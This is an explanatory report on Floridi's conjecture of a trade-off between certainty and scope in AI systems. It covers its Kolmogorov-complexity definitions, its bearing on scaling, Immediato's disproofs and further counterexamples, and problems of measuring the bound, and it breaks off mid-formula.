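# The Floridi conjecture on certainty and scope in AI, and what it implies about the limits of scaling

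## What the conjecture says

The Floridi conjecture, proposed in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025), is that no artificial intelligence (AI) system can be both provably free of error and very broad in what it handles. A pocket calculator can be infallible because it does only arithmetic, and only to a fixed number of digits. In Floridi's view, a system that accepts photographs, prose or video and produces poems or computer programs cannot perform perfectly, and its developers can make perfect performance possible only by narrowing what the system handles.

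Floridi is a philosopher at Yale University and the founding director of its Digital Ethics Center. Much of his earlier work concerns the philosophy of information. He did not present the tension between certainty and scope as a discovery. Practitioners had long suspected it, and he cited four bodies of earlier research, from logic to learning theory, that seemed to him to support it. He added an inequality, with defined quantities on one side and a constant on the other, so that other people could try to prove or disprove it.

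The conjecture bears on the debate about scaling, which means improving AI models by making them larger and training them on more data. Floridi wrote that past a certain breadth, a system has errors that "no amount of training or engineering can eliminate". If he is right, scaling cannot make such a system perfectly reliable.

Few people have written about the conjecture itself. Alberto Messina commented on it and found mistakes in its first formulation. Generoso Immediato, who has worked on autonomous transport systems, wrote two preprints about it in 2025. *Epistemic Trade-Off*, from July, argued that engineers and regulators could not use the inequality, and *No Universal Hyperbola*, from December, offered a formal disproof.

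### Symbolic and generative AI

Floridi starts by contrasting two families of AI. Symbolic AI, which he places roughly between 1956 and 2010, reasons by applying explicit rules to formal symbols. People write the rules, and the program searches through possibilities or deduces conclusions. An expert system for medical diagnosis, for example, might hold several hundred rules that link symptoms to diseases. Because each step applies a stated rule, a mathematician can sometimes prove that the program will give the right result for every input it accepts. However, the inputs must already be structured. Such a program can interpret little of a photograph or a rambling letter, and small irregularities in the data can make it fail.

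Generative AI, which he dates from about 2017, uses large neural networks trained on enormous collections of text, images or code. The networks learn statistical patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. They produce output by sampling, drawing each piece of the answer from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. These systems cope well with noise and with material that nobody prepared for them. Developers can report how often they succeed on a test but cannot prove that the next answer will be correct, and the systems' internal reasoning remains hard to inspect.

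The division is a simplification. In his July critique, Immediato asked whether a clean boundary still makes sense when so many systems combine both approaches. His objection applies more to the conjecture's motivation than to its content, because the inequality covers any AI system, however it was built, and refers only to the system's certainty and scope.

### Scaling

A neural network contains many adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers have found that, over wide ranges, a model's error falls in a regular way as these quantities rise, and they call the fitted curves neural scaling laws. The curves typically flatten, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times more resources than the last. More recently, developers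 have also scaled the computation a model uses while answering, for instance by letting it work through a problem at length before it replies.

Scaling laws of this kind describe a model's average error over many test examples. Floridi measures certainty by the single input on which a system does worst, and the average error can keep falling while the worst case stays the same. Much of the difficulty in drawing conclusions about scaling from the conjecture comes from this difference.

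### Kolmogorov complexity

Floridi measures breadth using Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from theoretical computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that object. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published on it in the 1960s.

A one-line program can produce a string of one million zeros by printing a zero one million times. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits and the rest of the program is short, so the string's complexity is tiny compared with its length. A string of one million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the shortest program that produces it has to contain the string more or less as it stands. Its complexity is therefore about a million bits, thousands of times that of the string of zeros.

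A random string usually cannot be compressed much, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language used, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. That difference is negligible for a string of a million bits but can be decisive for a very small object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary inputs. A file compressor gives an upper bound by producing one short description, but it cannot show that no shorter one exists. Immediato's central objection in his July critique was that a safety engineer cannot audit a quantity that nobody can calculate.

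K applies to sets as well as strings if there is a fixed way to encode sets as strings. Floridi did not specify an encoding or choose between the two standard variants of K, plain and prefix-free, which differ in whether a program must mark its own end. Immediato had to make both choices in the December preprint before he could test the claim.

### Certainty, scope and the inequality

Let I be the set of all inputs that an AI system M can receive, O the set of all outputs it can give, and f the function that maps each input to M's output. Each input x also has a correct output, which Floridi calls the specification and writes Spec(x). M makes an error when f(x) differs from Spec(x).

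**Certainty** is one minus the error probability on the input where the system does worst:

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)], with x ranging over all of I

Pr stands for probability, and "sup", short for supremum, means the highest value over all the inputs. C(M) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a system can receive a million different questions, always answers all but one correctly, and gets that one wrong half the time. Its average accuracy is 99.99995%, but its certainty is only 0.5. If it always fails on that one question, its certainty is 0, the same as for a system that fails on every question.

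The measure is even stricter for deterministic programs. A deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same input, so its error probability on that input is either 0 or 1. Its certainty is therefore 1 if it never errs and 0 if it errs on any input.

Floridi also says that a C(M) of 1 amounts to a formal guarantee that the system is right on every input, but the formula does not require proof. A program could be correct on every input without anyone being able to prove it. The formula would then give it a certainty of 1, while Floridi's description would not. This difference matters for the argument about scaling because it is much easier to show that nobody can prove a large model correct than to show that the model must sometimes be wrong.

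Spec(x) also assumes that every input has one correct output. This is harmless for addition. But many outputs would be acceptable for a request to write a poem or summarise a long report, and people would disagree over some of them, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before the system's certainty has a value.

**Scope** is the complexity of the input set plus that of the output set:

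S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

Floridi measures a system's scope by how much information it takes to specify its possible inputs and outputs, and intends this as a proxy for the richness of the domain. The measure does not depend on the system's inner workings.

**The conjecture** is that a constant k exists, the same for every system, such that

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" AI system M. In Immediato's restatement, k lies strictly between 0 and 1. Floridi expected it to be small. He added the words "sufficiently expressive" to set aside trivial devices with extremely restricted domains, but he gave no test for deciding which systems qualify.

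On a plot of certainty against scope, the points where the product of the two equals k form a hyperbola, and every real system should lie on or below it. A system of scope S(M) can therefore have a certainty of at most k/S(M). If its scope exceeds k, its worst-case error is at least 1 − k/S(M).

| Scope | Highest certainty allowed | Lowest worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 0 |
| 2k | 0.5 | 50% |
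| 10k | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000k | 0.001 | 99.9% |

These values imply that a very broad system must have at least one input on which it almost always fails, which is a much stronger claim than Floridi's phrase "some irreducible uncertainty" suggests. The system could still perform excellently on every other input, because the bound concerns only the worst one.

Immediato pointed out that the units also don't match. Scope is measured in bits, while k is a pure number, so the inequality compares different kinds of quantity until someone specifies how to convert between them.

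### The two corollaries

Floridi draws two consequences. In what he calls the provable-certainty regime, a system that never errs (C(M) = 1) must have a scope no greater than k (S(M) ≤ k). In the wide-scope regime, a system whose scope exceeds k (S(M) > k) must have some chance of error on at least one input (C(M) < 1).

These two statements are equivalent, because saying that perfect certainty requires a scope of at most k is the same as saying that a scope above k rules it out. The wide-scope version gets more attention because Floridi attaches his remark about training and engineering to it, and because it describes the systems that companies now sell.

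His wording there goes a little beyond the mathematics. He writes of an irreducible "error (or hallucination) rate", where a hallucination is a confident but false statement by a generative model. A rate suggests how often users will meet an error in ordinary use, but C(M) < 1 implies only that at least one possible input carries some risk. If that input is a string of characters that no one will ever type, the error rate in practice could still be zero.

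### A calculator and GPT-4

Floridi illustrates the conjecture by comparing a simple calculator with GPT-4, the large language model OpenAI released in 2023. The calculator does arithmetic on single-digit whole numbers. With ten possible digits on each side and four operations, it has at most 400 possible inputs, and a programmer could check them all quickly. Its scope is very small, and its certainty can be perfect. GPT-4 accepts an immense range of prompts in ordinary language and produces long, varied text. Floridi assigns it a very large K(I) and K(O), and so a large scope, which by the inequality would exclude perfect certainty.

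The comparison makes the intention clear and is hard to dispute as a description of the two products, but the formal measure of scope may not give the same result. Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard a set is to describe, which can differ greatly from how many members it has. Suppose GPT-4's input set consists of every string of characters up to some maximum length. That set is enormous, but a very short program can list it by going through the strings in order and stopping at the limit. The calculator and the language model might then differ in scope by little more than the bits needed to specify the alphabet and the length limit.

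A defender could answer that the relevant inputs are meaningful prompts, the ones a person might really send, and that this set has no short description. This is plausible and probably closer to what Floridi means by the richness of unstructured data. But his definition refers to the inputs the function accepts, and a language model also accepts meaningless prompts. The example therefore supports the intuition behind the conjecture but does not show that K(I) + K(O) captures it.

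### Where scaling comes in

The conjecture relates to the debate about scaling only through its wide-scope corollary. Floridi's paper contains no claims about scaling laws, how much computation future models will need, or when any level of capability will arrive.

A model's scope, S(M), depends only on its sets of possible inputs and outputs. Doubling the model's parameters or training it on ten times as much text leaves both sets unchanged if the model still takes in and produces text, so its scope and the ceiling k/S(M) on its certainty also stay the same. More training can raise the model's certainty towards that ceiling but not past it. If the developer uses the extra resources to add new kinds of material, such as images or sound, describing the input and output sets would normally take more information, so the scope would rise and the ceiling would fall.

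The inequality limits only worst-case error, so average error can fall as far as scaling can push it. A model could go from failing on one question in ten to failing on one in a billion and still satisfy the bound, as long as it did badly on some input. The inequality also does not limit how difficult a task a model can complete or how much economic value it can produce. Using the conjecture to argue that progress in AI will soon slow down requires a premise that the paper does not contain, for instance that the remaining worst-case errors are the ones that matter in use.

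The conjecture is also broader than the usual criticism of scaling. Critics of large neural networks often recommend a different design, but the conjecture applies to all sufficiently expressive systems, whatever method of "training or engineering" produces them. If it holds, a system that combines neural networks with logic faces the same limit as a neural network alone. Floridi allows that a system both essentially perfect and wide-ranging would point towards a fundamentally new kind of architecture, but such a system would refute the conjecture.

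### What Floridi draws from it

Most of the consequences Floridi himself discusses concern design and regulation. He expects formal proof of correctness to remain possible only for systems in tightly bounded settings, and he recommends building AI in layers, with a small, verifiable core for safety-critical work and learned components around it to handle unpredictable real-world conditions. In a self-driving car, for example, the braking controller could be proven to behave correctly under stated conditions, while a neural network interprets the camera images and makes occasional mistakes. Designers would place buffers and fallback mechanisms between the two to limit the effects of its mistakes.

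The arrangement is sensible whether or not the inequality is true. But the car as a whole still receives camera images, so its scope is wide and the inequality's bound on certainty applies to it. A proof about the brakes rules out one class of failure, but the camera system can still miss a pedestrian.

Floridi suggests that testers report two values, coverage and confidence, instead of a single score. He also advises suspicion when a system appears to combine human-level competence across many tasks with near-perfect accuracy, because either the tasks are narrower than they look or the accuracy might not hold in the worst case. Only the second possibility follows from his formula, which bounds worst-case error. A broad system can average 99.9% accuracy without violating that bound, so a high score on a broad test would not be evidence against the conjecture.

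Floridi argues that when regulators demand no accidents, this conflicts with demanding that a vehicle handle the full complexity of open roads. He thinks they should instead require a known and manageable level of risk, backed by fallbacks, insurance and periodic audits. He places the burden of proof on anyone whose policy assumes perfect correctness in an open domain.

### Publication and correction

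Floridi posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 11 June 2025. It then appeared as article 93 in volume 38 of *Philosophy & Technology*, which he has edited since 2010. A correction followed as article 133 of the same volume, and he posted a third version of the preprint on 2 August 2025.

In his acknowledgements, Floridi thanks Messina for showing him that an earlier published formulation of the conjecture contained mistakes, but he does not say what they were. He also thanks Claudio Novelli for noticing that the original graph of the trade-off was wrong, and David Watson for catching some imprecise language.

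The inequality has circulated in more than one form. Floridi's paper has given it as 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ k, with k greater than 0, and Immediato quoted it that way in July 2025, citing the journal article. In December, Immediato cited both the article and the correction, and gave C(M) × S(M) ≤ k. Because multiplication comes before subtraction, the July form limits the product to at most 1 − k, which is the same claim as the December form with 1 − k in place of k. However, the corollaries fit only the December form. Under the July form, perfect certainty would cap scope at 1 − k, whereas the cap in Floridi's text is k.

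Adding a pair of brackets would change the claim much more. If the July form means (1 − C(M)) × S(M) ≥ k, the worst-case error, 1 − C(M), must be at least k/S(M), which shrinks as scope grows. A broader system could then come closer to perfection than a narrow one, which is the opposite of what Floridi argues. Perfect certainty would also be impossible at any scope, because zero error times any scope is zero, so a calculator that qualified as sufficiently expressive would refute the claim. Both corollaries and all of the surrounding discussion count against this reading and match C(M) × S(M) ≤ k.

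### A conjecture, with its status left open

Floridi presented the inequality as unproven and invited others to settle it. He suggested that someone might derive it from information theory or computational complexity theory. Someone might also refute it, either with a mathematical argument or by building a system that violates it. He thought a refutation would be the most startling result, because it would reveal a way to design AI that combines certainty with breadth. Or the trade-off might persist as an "empirical regularity", a pattern that holds in practice without being a mathematical law. In a footnote, he wrote that he was glad not to have to choose, but that if forced he would probably pick the empirical regularity.

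That preference is in tension with the wide-scope corollary. A theorem could justify saying that no amount of training or engineering will remove an error, because it covers systems that nobody has built yet. A regularity only summarises the systems people have observed so far, and the next one may not fit it.

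## Whether the inequality is true as written

The inequality is false as written. Immediato's *No Universal Hyperbola* gives a proof for each of the two standard variants of Kolmogorov complexity. Both proofs are valid, although the one for the prefix-free variant requires k to be small. Simpler counterexamples work for k of any size. All of these rely on the way Floridi measures scope, so they refute his formula without settling whether broad systems tend to be less reliable than narrow ones.

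In July 2025, Immediato wrote that the formula could not be "proven or disproven". By December he had made it testable by fixing an encoding and treating plain and prefix-free complexity separately. He also replaced "sufficiently expressive" with a class of systems he called admissible. A system is admissible if its sets of possible inputs and outputs are finite and nonempty, and it gives an output for every input. He put no limit on how complicated the two sets could be.

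Immediato submitted the ten-page preprint on 21 December 2025, and it appeared on arXiv in January 2026. Its arXiv record lists one version and no journal, and there appears to be no peer-reviewed version. No one, including Floridi, appears to have published a reply. The proofs are short and use only textbook facts, so readers can check them themselves.

### The proof for prefix-free complexity

In the prefix-free variant, every program has to mark its own end, so no valid program can be the beginning of a longer one. The empty program, which has no bits, is the beginning of every program. A machine that accepted it could therefore accept no other program, and could not produce every possible object. So every valid program has at least one bit, which means K(I) and K(O) are each at least 1, and S(M) is at least 2 for every system.

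Immediato concludes from this minimum that no system with a certainty of 1/2 or more can satisfy the inequality. To satisfy C(M) × S(M) ≤ k, such a system would need a scope of at most k/C(M), which is at most 2k. He takes k to be below 1, so the scope would have to be below 2, but every system has a scope of at least 2.

Each step is correct, and the result is worse for the conjecture than it first looks. If every system has a scope of at least 2, the inequality limits every sufficiently expressive system to a certainty of at most k/2, which is below 1/2. Even the narrowest such system would have to fail more than half the time on some input. No system could then occupy what Floridi calls the provable-certainty regime.

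Immediato describes this as an internal inconsistency, but the inequality leads to a contradiction only if at least one sufficiently expressive system has a certainty of 1/2 or more. Floridi clearly believes that such systems exist. His examples of software with full guarantees of correctness include type checkers, which catch certain kinds of mistake in programs; SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true; and Coq, which checks mathematical proofs.

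The proof works only if k is small. If k were 2 or more, a perfect system with a scope of 2 would satisfy the inequality and the contradiction would disappear. Floridi requires only that k be greater than 0 and says he expects it to be small. However, in the version of his formula that reads 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ k, the product can be at most 1 − k, which is below 1 for any positive k. Immediato's assumption is therefore a fair reading of what Floridi published.

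A defender could also change the units. If scope were measured in thousands of bits, the minimum would be 0.002 instead of 2, and a perfect system could easily fit under a k of 0.9. Immediato says his proof does not depend on how anyone normalises scope. That is true of his proof for plain complexity, but not of this one.

### The proof for plain complexity

In the plain variant, programs do not have to mark their own end. The empty program is allowed, so one object can have a complexity of zero, and the minimum scope of 2 no longer applies. Immediato therefore uses a different argument, in which he constructs a system that breaks the inequality:

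1. Choose any finite set of inputs, I.
2. Pick a number of bits, T. There are at most 2ᵀ⁺¹ − 1 programs of T bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many finite sets. So some finite sets have a complexity greater than T, however large T is.
3. Use this fact to choose an output set O that is complex enough to make K(I) + K(O) greater than k.
4. Choose any specification that gives each input one correct output from O, and build a system that follows it exactly. Because I is finite, a lookup table that lists the answer for each input is enough.

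The system never errs, so its certainty is 1. The product C(M) × S(M) therefore equals the system's scope, which is greater than k.

This proof is also correct, and it proves more than Immediato claims. He states the result for k below 1, but none of the steps uses that condition, so the construction refutes the inequality for any finite k. It also works for prefix-free complexity, because that variant too has only finitely many short programs. Choosing a larger k or a larger unit can get around the first proof, but not this one.

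One weakness in Immediato's argument is that it does not require the system to use all of O. If I has a single member, the system can give only one output, yet K(O) might describe a million outputs that it never gives. Floridi could reasonably object that such a system has a narrow scope and that Immediato has inflated that scope with unused outputs. This is easy to fix by giving I as many members as O and matching each input to a different output, so that the system uses every output.

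If k is below 1, Floridi's own example of a pocket calculator refutes the inequality, and no new counterexample is needed. The calculator's inputs are sums and its outputs are numbers, so I and O are different sets. At most one object can have a complexity of zero, so at least one of the two sets has a complexity of at least one bit, and the calculator's scope is at least 1. Its certainty is 1, so the product of certainty and scope is at least 1, which is more than k. The same reasoning applies to any error-free program whose input and output sets differ, so it does not depend on the single-digit calculator, which Floridi might say is too trivial to count as sufficiently expressive.

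Immediato finally extends the result to any measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives a perfect system a score of 1, such as average accuracy or a measure that tolerates small errors. The inequality fails for all of these measures when k is below 1, because his proofs need only a perfect system, which scores 1 on each of them. Replacing worst-case error with average error therefore would not fix the formula. His conditions contain a small slip that does not affect the conclusion. They require the score to be above 0, but Floridi's certainty is 0 for a system that always fails on some input.

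### A simpler counterexample: copying

The following counterexample is new to this report. Let I be any finite set of strings, and let M be a system that returns each input unchanged, so its output set O is the same as I. If the correct output for each input is the input itself, M never errs and C(M) = 1. Its scope is K(I) + K(O), which is 2K(I). For any finite k, there is a set I with complexity greater than k/2, so the product of certainty and scope exceeds k.

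The system gives every output in O, so its scope doesn't include outputs it never produces. The argument works for both variants of Kolmogorov complexity and for any unit of measurement. Copying gives a certainty of 1 at arbitrarily large scopes, so under Floridi's definitions no curve can exclude perfect certainty beyond a certain scope. This applies to the hyperbola and to any other function that, as Floridi suggested, might relate error to scope instead.

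Suppose, for example, that k is one million and that I contains only one string, the results of 600,000 coin tosses written as zeros and ones. The string almost certainly has a complexity of about 600,000 bits, so the scope of the copying system is about 1.2 million, which is more than k.

The words "almost certainly" are hard to avoid. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) contains a proof that no program can list infinitely many strings whose complexity is at least half their length. If such a program existed, someone could modify it to stop at the first string on the list that is longer than 2n bits. That string would have a complexity of more than n. But the modified program would describe it using a fixed number of bits plus those needed to write down n (only about 20 when n is a million). For large enough n, that total is less than n, which is a contradiction.

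So a counterexample exists for every k, and tossing coins will almost certainly produce one, but no single algorithm can produce a guaranteed counterexample for every k. The refutation still holds because it requires only that the counterexamples exist.

Floridi hoped for a counterexample with "wide-ranging competence", but a copier has almost none. Its scope is large only by his formula.

### Why Kolmogorov complexity does not measure breadth

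*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the standard definition of a finite set's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of the set and then halts. A short program can list even an enormous set, such as the set of all possible prompts for GPT-4.

The set of all strings exactly one million bits long has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ members, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A program that lists them by counting up from all zeros to all ones would take only a few hundred bits in an ordinary programming language. *Information Distance* (2010) covers the general case of sets that have 2ᵈ members but a complexity of only about the logarithm of d.

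A set that contains just one string, made by tossing a coin a million times, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that lists the set has to produce the string, and a random string can hardly ever be compressed much. That is thousands of times the complexity of the set with 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ members.

Suppose one system accepts any million-bit string, which could encode a photograph, a long essay or a short piece of music, and another accepts only one string. Most people would say the first system has the broader input, but Floridi's formula gives it a far smaller K(I).

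The mismatch also appears in more ordinary devices. An adding machine that accepts any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has one million possible inputs, and a short program can list them all. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each pair and disables the machine for every pair that comes up tails. The machine now handles only about half of the original sums, but its scope has risen from a few hundred bits to about a million. The accepted pairs follow no pattern, so describing them takes about one bit for each of the million pairs.

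| Set of possible inputs | Members | Approximate complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of one million bits | 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | A few hundred bits |
| One random string of one million bits | 1 | One million bits |
| All pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 1,000,000 | A few hundred bits |
| A random half of those pairs | About 500,000 | One million bits |

Floridi's measure of scope, S(M), also has no term for the task. Suppose one program copies any message of up to a thousand characters and another answers it in up to a thousand characters. Both can receive every such message, and if both can also return every such message, they have the same I and O and therefore the same scope. Answering is harder than copying almost entirely because of the specification, which S(M) does not include.

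This matters for the debate about scaling because high scope was supposed to identify the systems that no amount of training could perfect. Scope as defined does not identify them, since a large language model that accepts every string up to some length could have a lower scope than the damaged adding machine.

### How strong the inequality would be

The damaged adding machine also shows how strict the inequality is. If the machine's scope is 1,000,000 and k is 0.9, its certainty can be at most 0.9/1,000,000, or 0.0000009. The machine would then have to add at least one pair of numbers it accepts wrongly at least 99.99991% of the time. Yet it is an ordinary adding machine with some of its inputs disabled, and it adds the remaining pairs exactly as it did before.

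Immediato makes the related objection that the formula allows less certainty solely because scope is large, even without evidence that the system has become less reliable. He warns that this could mislead people about large AI systems.

A deterministic system has a certainty of either 0 or 1, as the previous section explained. If its certainty is 0, the product is 0 and the inequality holds whatever the scope. If its certainty is 1, the inequality holds only when the scope is at most k. For these systems, then, the conjecture reduces to the claim that any system with a scope above k makes at least one mistake, and the gradual trade-off between certainty and scope that the hyperbola describes doesn't apply. This case covers modern systems as well as old ones, because a developer can in principle make a language model deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word.

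### Provable and actual correctness

Floridi's formula measures actual error, although he describes certainty as requiring proof. Below the formula, he says that C(M) gives the "tightest provable upper bound" on the system's maximum error rate. This wording is loose, because C(M) is a probability of success, so an upper bound on error would be 1 − C(M). But the word "provable" suggests a different quantity from the one in the formula, namely the certainty that someone can prove.

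Provable certainty can be defined as one minus the lowest upper limit on a system's worst-case error that anyone could prove in some agreed logic. If that logic proves only true statements, provable certainty can never exceed actual certainty, but it can be much lower. For example, a flawless neural network that nobody could prove correct would have an actual certainty of 1, but its provable certainty might be close to 0.

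The conjecture still fails if certainty means provable certainty. The proof that a copying program returns its input takes one line and is the same for every I, however complex. Immediato's lookup table is finite, so checking each entry against the specification proves it correct. The proof for the damaged adding machine follows from the proof for the intact one. All these systems have a provable certainty of 1, and their scope can be made arbitrarily large.

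On the actual reading, a certainty below 1 means that the system has some chance of error, while on the provable reading it means only that no proof of perfection exists. Floridi's statement that some error will remain despite all training and engineering therefore follows from the conjecture only on the actual reading. On the provable reading, further scaling could make a model correct on every input, but there would be no proof that it was.

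Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, similarly distinguishes being reliable from being able to justify a particular answer. He argues that a chatbot should state a disputed public fact categorically only if it can supply a certificate, grounds that an auditor can check and citizens can challenge. He also shows, under stated assumptions, that a system able to certify a yes or no in every case would amount to a decision procedure, a method that settles every question in its domain. Without such a procedure, the system can still assert or deny claims it can certify, but it cannot guarantee a verdict in every case. Jülich would have it answer "Undetermined" whenever the available certificates do not support exactly one side.

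An answer of "Undetermined" means that the underlying claim has not been proved, though it may still be true. General limits on verification, such as Rice's theorem on what any method can decide about arbitrary programs, likewise restrict what can be proved but do not by themselves create errors.

### Restricting "sufficiently expressive"

Floridi added the phrase "sufficiently expressive" to exclude trivial devices, but it does not exclude copiers and lookup tables, because his only measure of a domain is S(M), and by that measure their domains are very large. To exclude them, a defender of the inequality would need a different measure of breadth and would have to admit that S(M) does not measure breadth adequately.

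Immediato anticipated this defence and argued that any definition that excludes his finite systems would also exclude those that motivated the conjecture, such as calculators and symbolic programs. This does not follow, because a defender could exclude some finite systems and keep others, for instance by requiring a system to accept ordinary language and give useful replies.

Restricting the domain alone cannot make the conjecture true, for a reason that does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity. For any finite set of inputs, however rich, and any specification that assigns each input a correct output, a lookup table containing those outputs has a certainty of 1. Such a table exists even for the set of all questions that fit on a page, provided that someone has settled what counts as the right answer to each. A defender of the conjecture therefore has to restrict the systems it covers.

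The most promising restriction is on size. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, while physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰, so nobody could build a lookup table for all those strings. Counting only systems that could be built would exclude this table and others like it, and it would fit Floridi's interest in real engineering.

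However, some counterexamples are easy to build. The damaged adding machine needs a list of a million yes-or-no entries, which takes 125 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The copier in the example where k is one million needs to store a 600,000-bit string. If k were a billion, the same systems with larger lists would still fit on an ordinary computer. The restriction would protect the inequality only if k were so large that no buildable system could exceed it, and the inequality would then place no limit on any system people could build.

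A perfect table can exist without developers being able to find it by scaling. Training a neural network on examples is one way to search for a function, and it may never reach the perfect one. The counterexamples refute the general law that was supposed to guarantee failure, but they are not evidence that a larger language model will be free of error.

### Excluding lookup tables and copying

A defender who instead explicitly bans lookup tables and copying would also have to show that no permitted system can compute the same function as a banned one, and the conjecture gives no reason to believe this. Floridi models a system as a function from inputs to outputs, and both certainty, C(M), and scope, S(M), depend only on that function, its two sets and the specification. If a neural network computes the same function as a lookup table that breaks the inequality, it has the same certainty and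 scope, so it breaks the inequality too.

Some lookup tables are also useful. Suppose a telephone company assigns random seven-digit numbers to a million subscribers and keeps an electronic directory. Describing which of the ten million possible numbers are in use takes about 4.7 million bits, so the directory's scope is at least that large. With k at 0.9, the inequality would limit the directory's certainty to about 0.0000002, but a directory that matches the company's records has a certainty of 1.

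The ban would still allow the damaged adding machine, because the machine calculates its answers. It would also allow a program that sorts lists drawn from a complicated collection, or one that converts a complicated set of words to capital letters. A defender of the conjecture could keep excluding such programs one at a time, but "sufficiently expressive" would then come to mean "obeys the inequality", and the conjecture would be true by definition.

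### Retreating to an empirical regularity

The last defence, which Floridi himself leaned towards, is that the trade-off is only an empirical regularity. Such a pattern can have exceptions, so a copier or a telephone directory would not refute it. This position is reasonable, and none of the proofs above counts against it.

Observations of the large AI models built so far give little support to the inequality. Each of these models, when run deterministically, very plausibly gives a wrong answer to at least one possible question. If so, each has a certainty of 0, and the inequality holds for all of them whatever their scope and whatever the value of k. The same observations would fit any other curve that falls from high certainty to low, and they would also fit if certainty and scope were unrelated. They cannot show that certainty falls as scope rises, because every broad system in the sample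 would have the lowest possible certainty.

This leaves the observation that every broad, learned system so far makes mistakes. That observation does not give a value for k, so it does not identify a level of scope beyond which mistakes become unavoidable. Anyone arguing that larger models will keep making mistakes needs a different reason.

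## Whether the trade-off can be measured or restated

Floridi meant the conjecture to guide engineers and regulators as well as theorists. That requires estimating the certainty and scope of a real system, which would be a problem even if the inequality were true. Immediato raised this problem in his July 2025 critique (posted to arXiv on 26 August), five months before his disproof.

### A bound that nobody can compute

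No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Immediato regards file compressors as a poor substitute. A compressor's results depend on the context and on its implementation, so two auditors could report different scopes for the same system.

A more serious problem is that a compressor gives only an upper limit on scope, and an auditor needs a lower limit to conclude that certainty must be low. Suppose k is 0.9 and a compressor reduces the description of the two sets to 5,000 bits. The auditor cannot tell from this result whether a much shorter description exists. If the true scope is 5,000, the system's certainty can be at most 0.00018, but if the true scope is only 2, its certainty can be as high as 0.45.

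Mathematical proof rarely fills this gap. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any fixed, consistent set of axioms, there is a level of complexity that no particular string can be proved to exceed, even though almost all long strings do exceed it. Someone who generates a string by tossing coins can be nearly certain that it is complex because they know how it was made, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the set of all meaningful prompts.

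Certainty is also hard to measure. If a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random and the system handles all of them correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the system's average error rate is below about 0.03%. The system's certainty could still be 0, because it might always fail on an input that the tester did not draw. A tester can show that certainty is low by finding one input on which the system reliably fails, but showing that it is high requires trying every input or proving something about the program.

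A defender can answer that a limit may be informative even if nobody can compute it, as is true of many results about Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a counting argument shows that almost all strings are nearly incompressible without computing the complexity of any of them. Immediato's own work supports this point, because he later disproved the inequality without computing the complexity of any set.

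So the inequality can be true or false regardless of whether anyone can compute scope. To use it in design, though, someone would need a value for the limit, k, or at least a reliable rule such as "narrowing the inputs raises the ceiling on certainty". Nobody has a value for k, and the rule is unreliable, because disabling half of an adding machine's inputs at random increases its scope. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes channel capacity as the highest rate at which a channel can transmit information reliably. Engineers, by contrast, can calculate this limit for many kinds of channel, so they know how much improvement is still possible.

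Immediato suggests that Bayesian reasoning and algorithmic probability already offer computable ways to handle uncertainty. Algorithmic probability is a bad example because nobody can compute it exactly. It gives more weight to objects that short programs can produce, and it is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly either.

### Users, oversight and time

Immediato also objects that the formula treats certainty and scope as properties of the machine alone. He uses the term "epistemic entanglement" for how a system's reliability and range of uses depend on its surroundings and the people who work with it. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customers. Without any change to the model, customers see fewer errors if a clerk corrects the drafts, and the range of inputs shrinks if the bank's website accepts only questions about lost cards.

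One reply is to count the clerk and the website as parts of the system, which Floridi's definitions allow because they require only a function from inputs to outputs. But certainty and scope would then describe one deployment, so a regulator could not assess a model once and apply the result to every product built on it. The constant k would also have to be the same for every combination of people and machines, and Floridi gives no reason to expect that.

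The formula also has no time dimension. The correct answer to "Who is the president of France?" can change after an election, so a system that answered every question correctly on Sunday could have a certainty of 0 on Monday without any change to its program. This is easy to fix by measuring certainty at a stated time. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which sets out a formal account of justified reliance on AI systems, similarly defines a component that reasons by rules as correct at time t if every result it returns follows from the system's rules at that time. Immediato, however, wants a model to describe how a system's reliability changes as its developers update it and its users adapt, and adding a date to the inequality would still not do that.

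### Tasks without a single correct answer

When someone asks for a poem, Spec(x) has no definite value, so certainty has none either. Floridi reinforces this problem when he compares the conjecture to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea of underdetermination, that the evidence never singles out one theory. He argues that rich inputs similarly allow many interpretations, so a system that deals with unrestricted reality cannot always settle on one assured correct response.

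This could mean that several responses are correct, in which case his formula needs a new definition of error. It could also mean that only one is correct but the input does not reveal which. In that case the formula works unchanged, and the system errs because it lacks information.

If several responses are correct, a simple repair is to replace Spec(x) with a set of acceptable outputs, A(x), and count an error only when the output falls outside the set:

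C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) is not in A(x)], with x ranging over all of I

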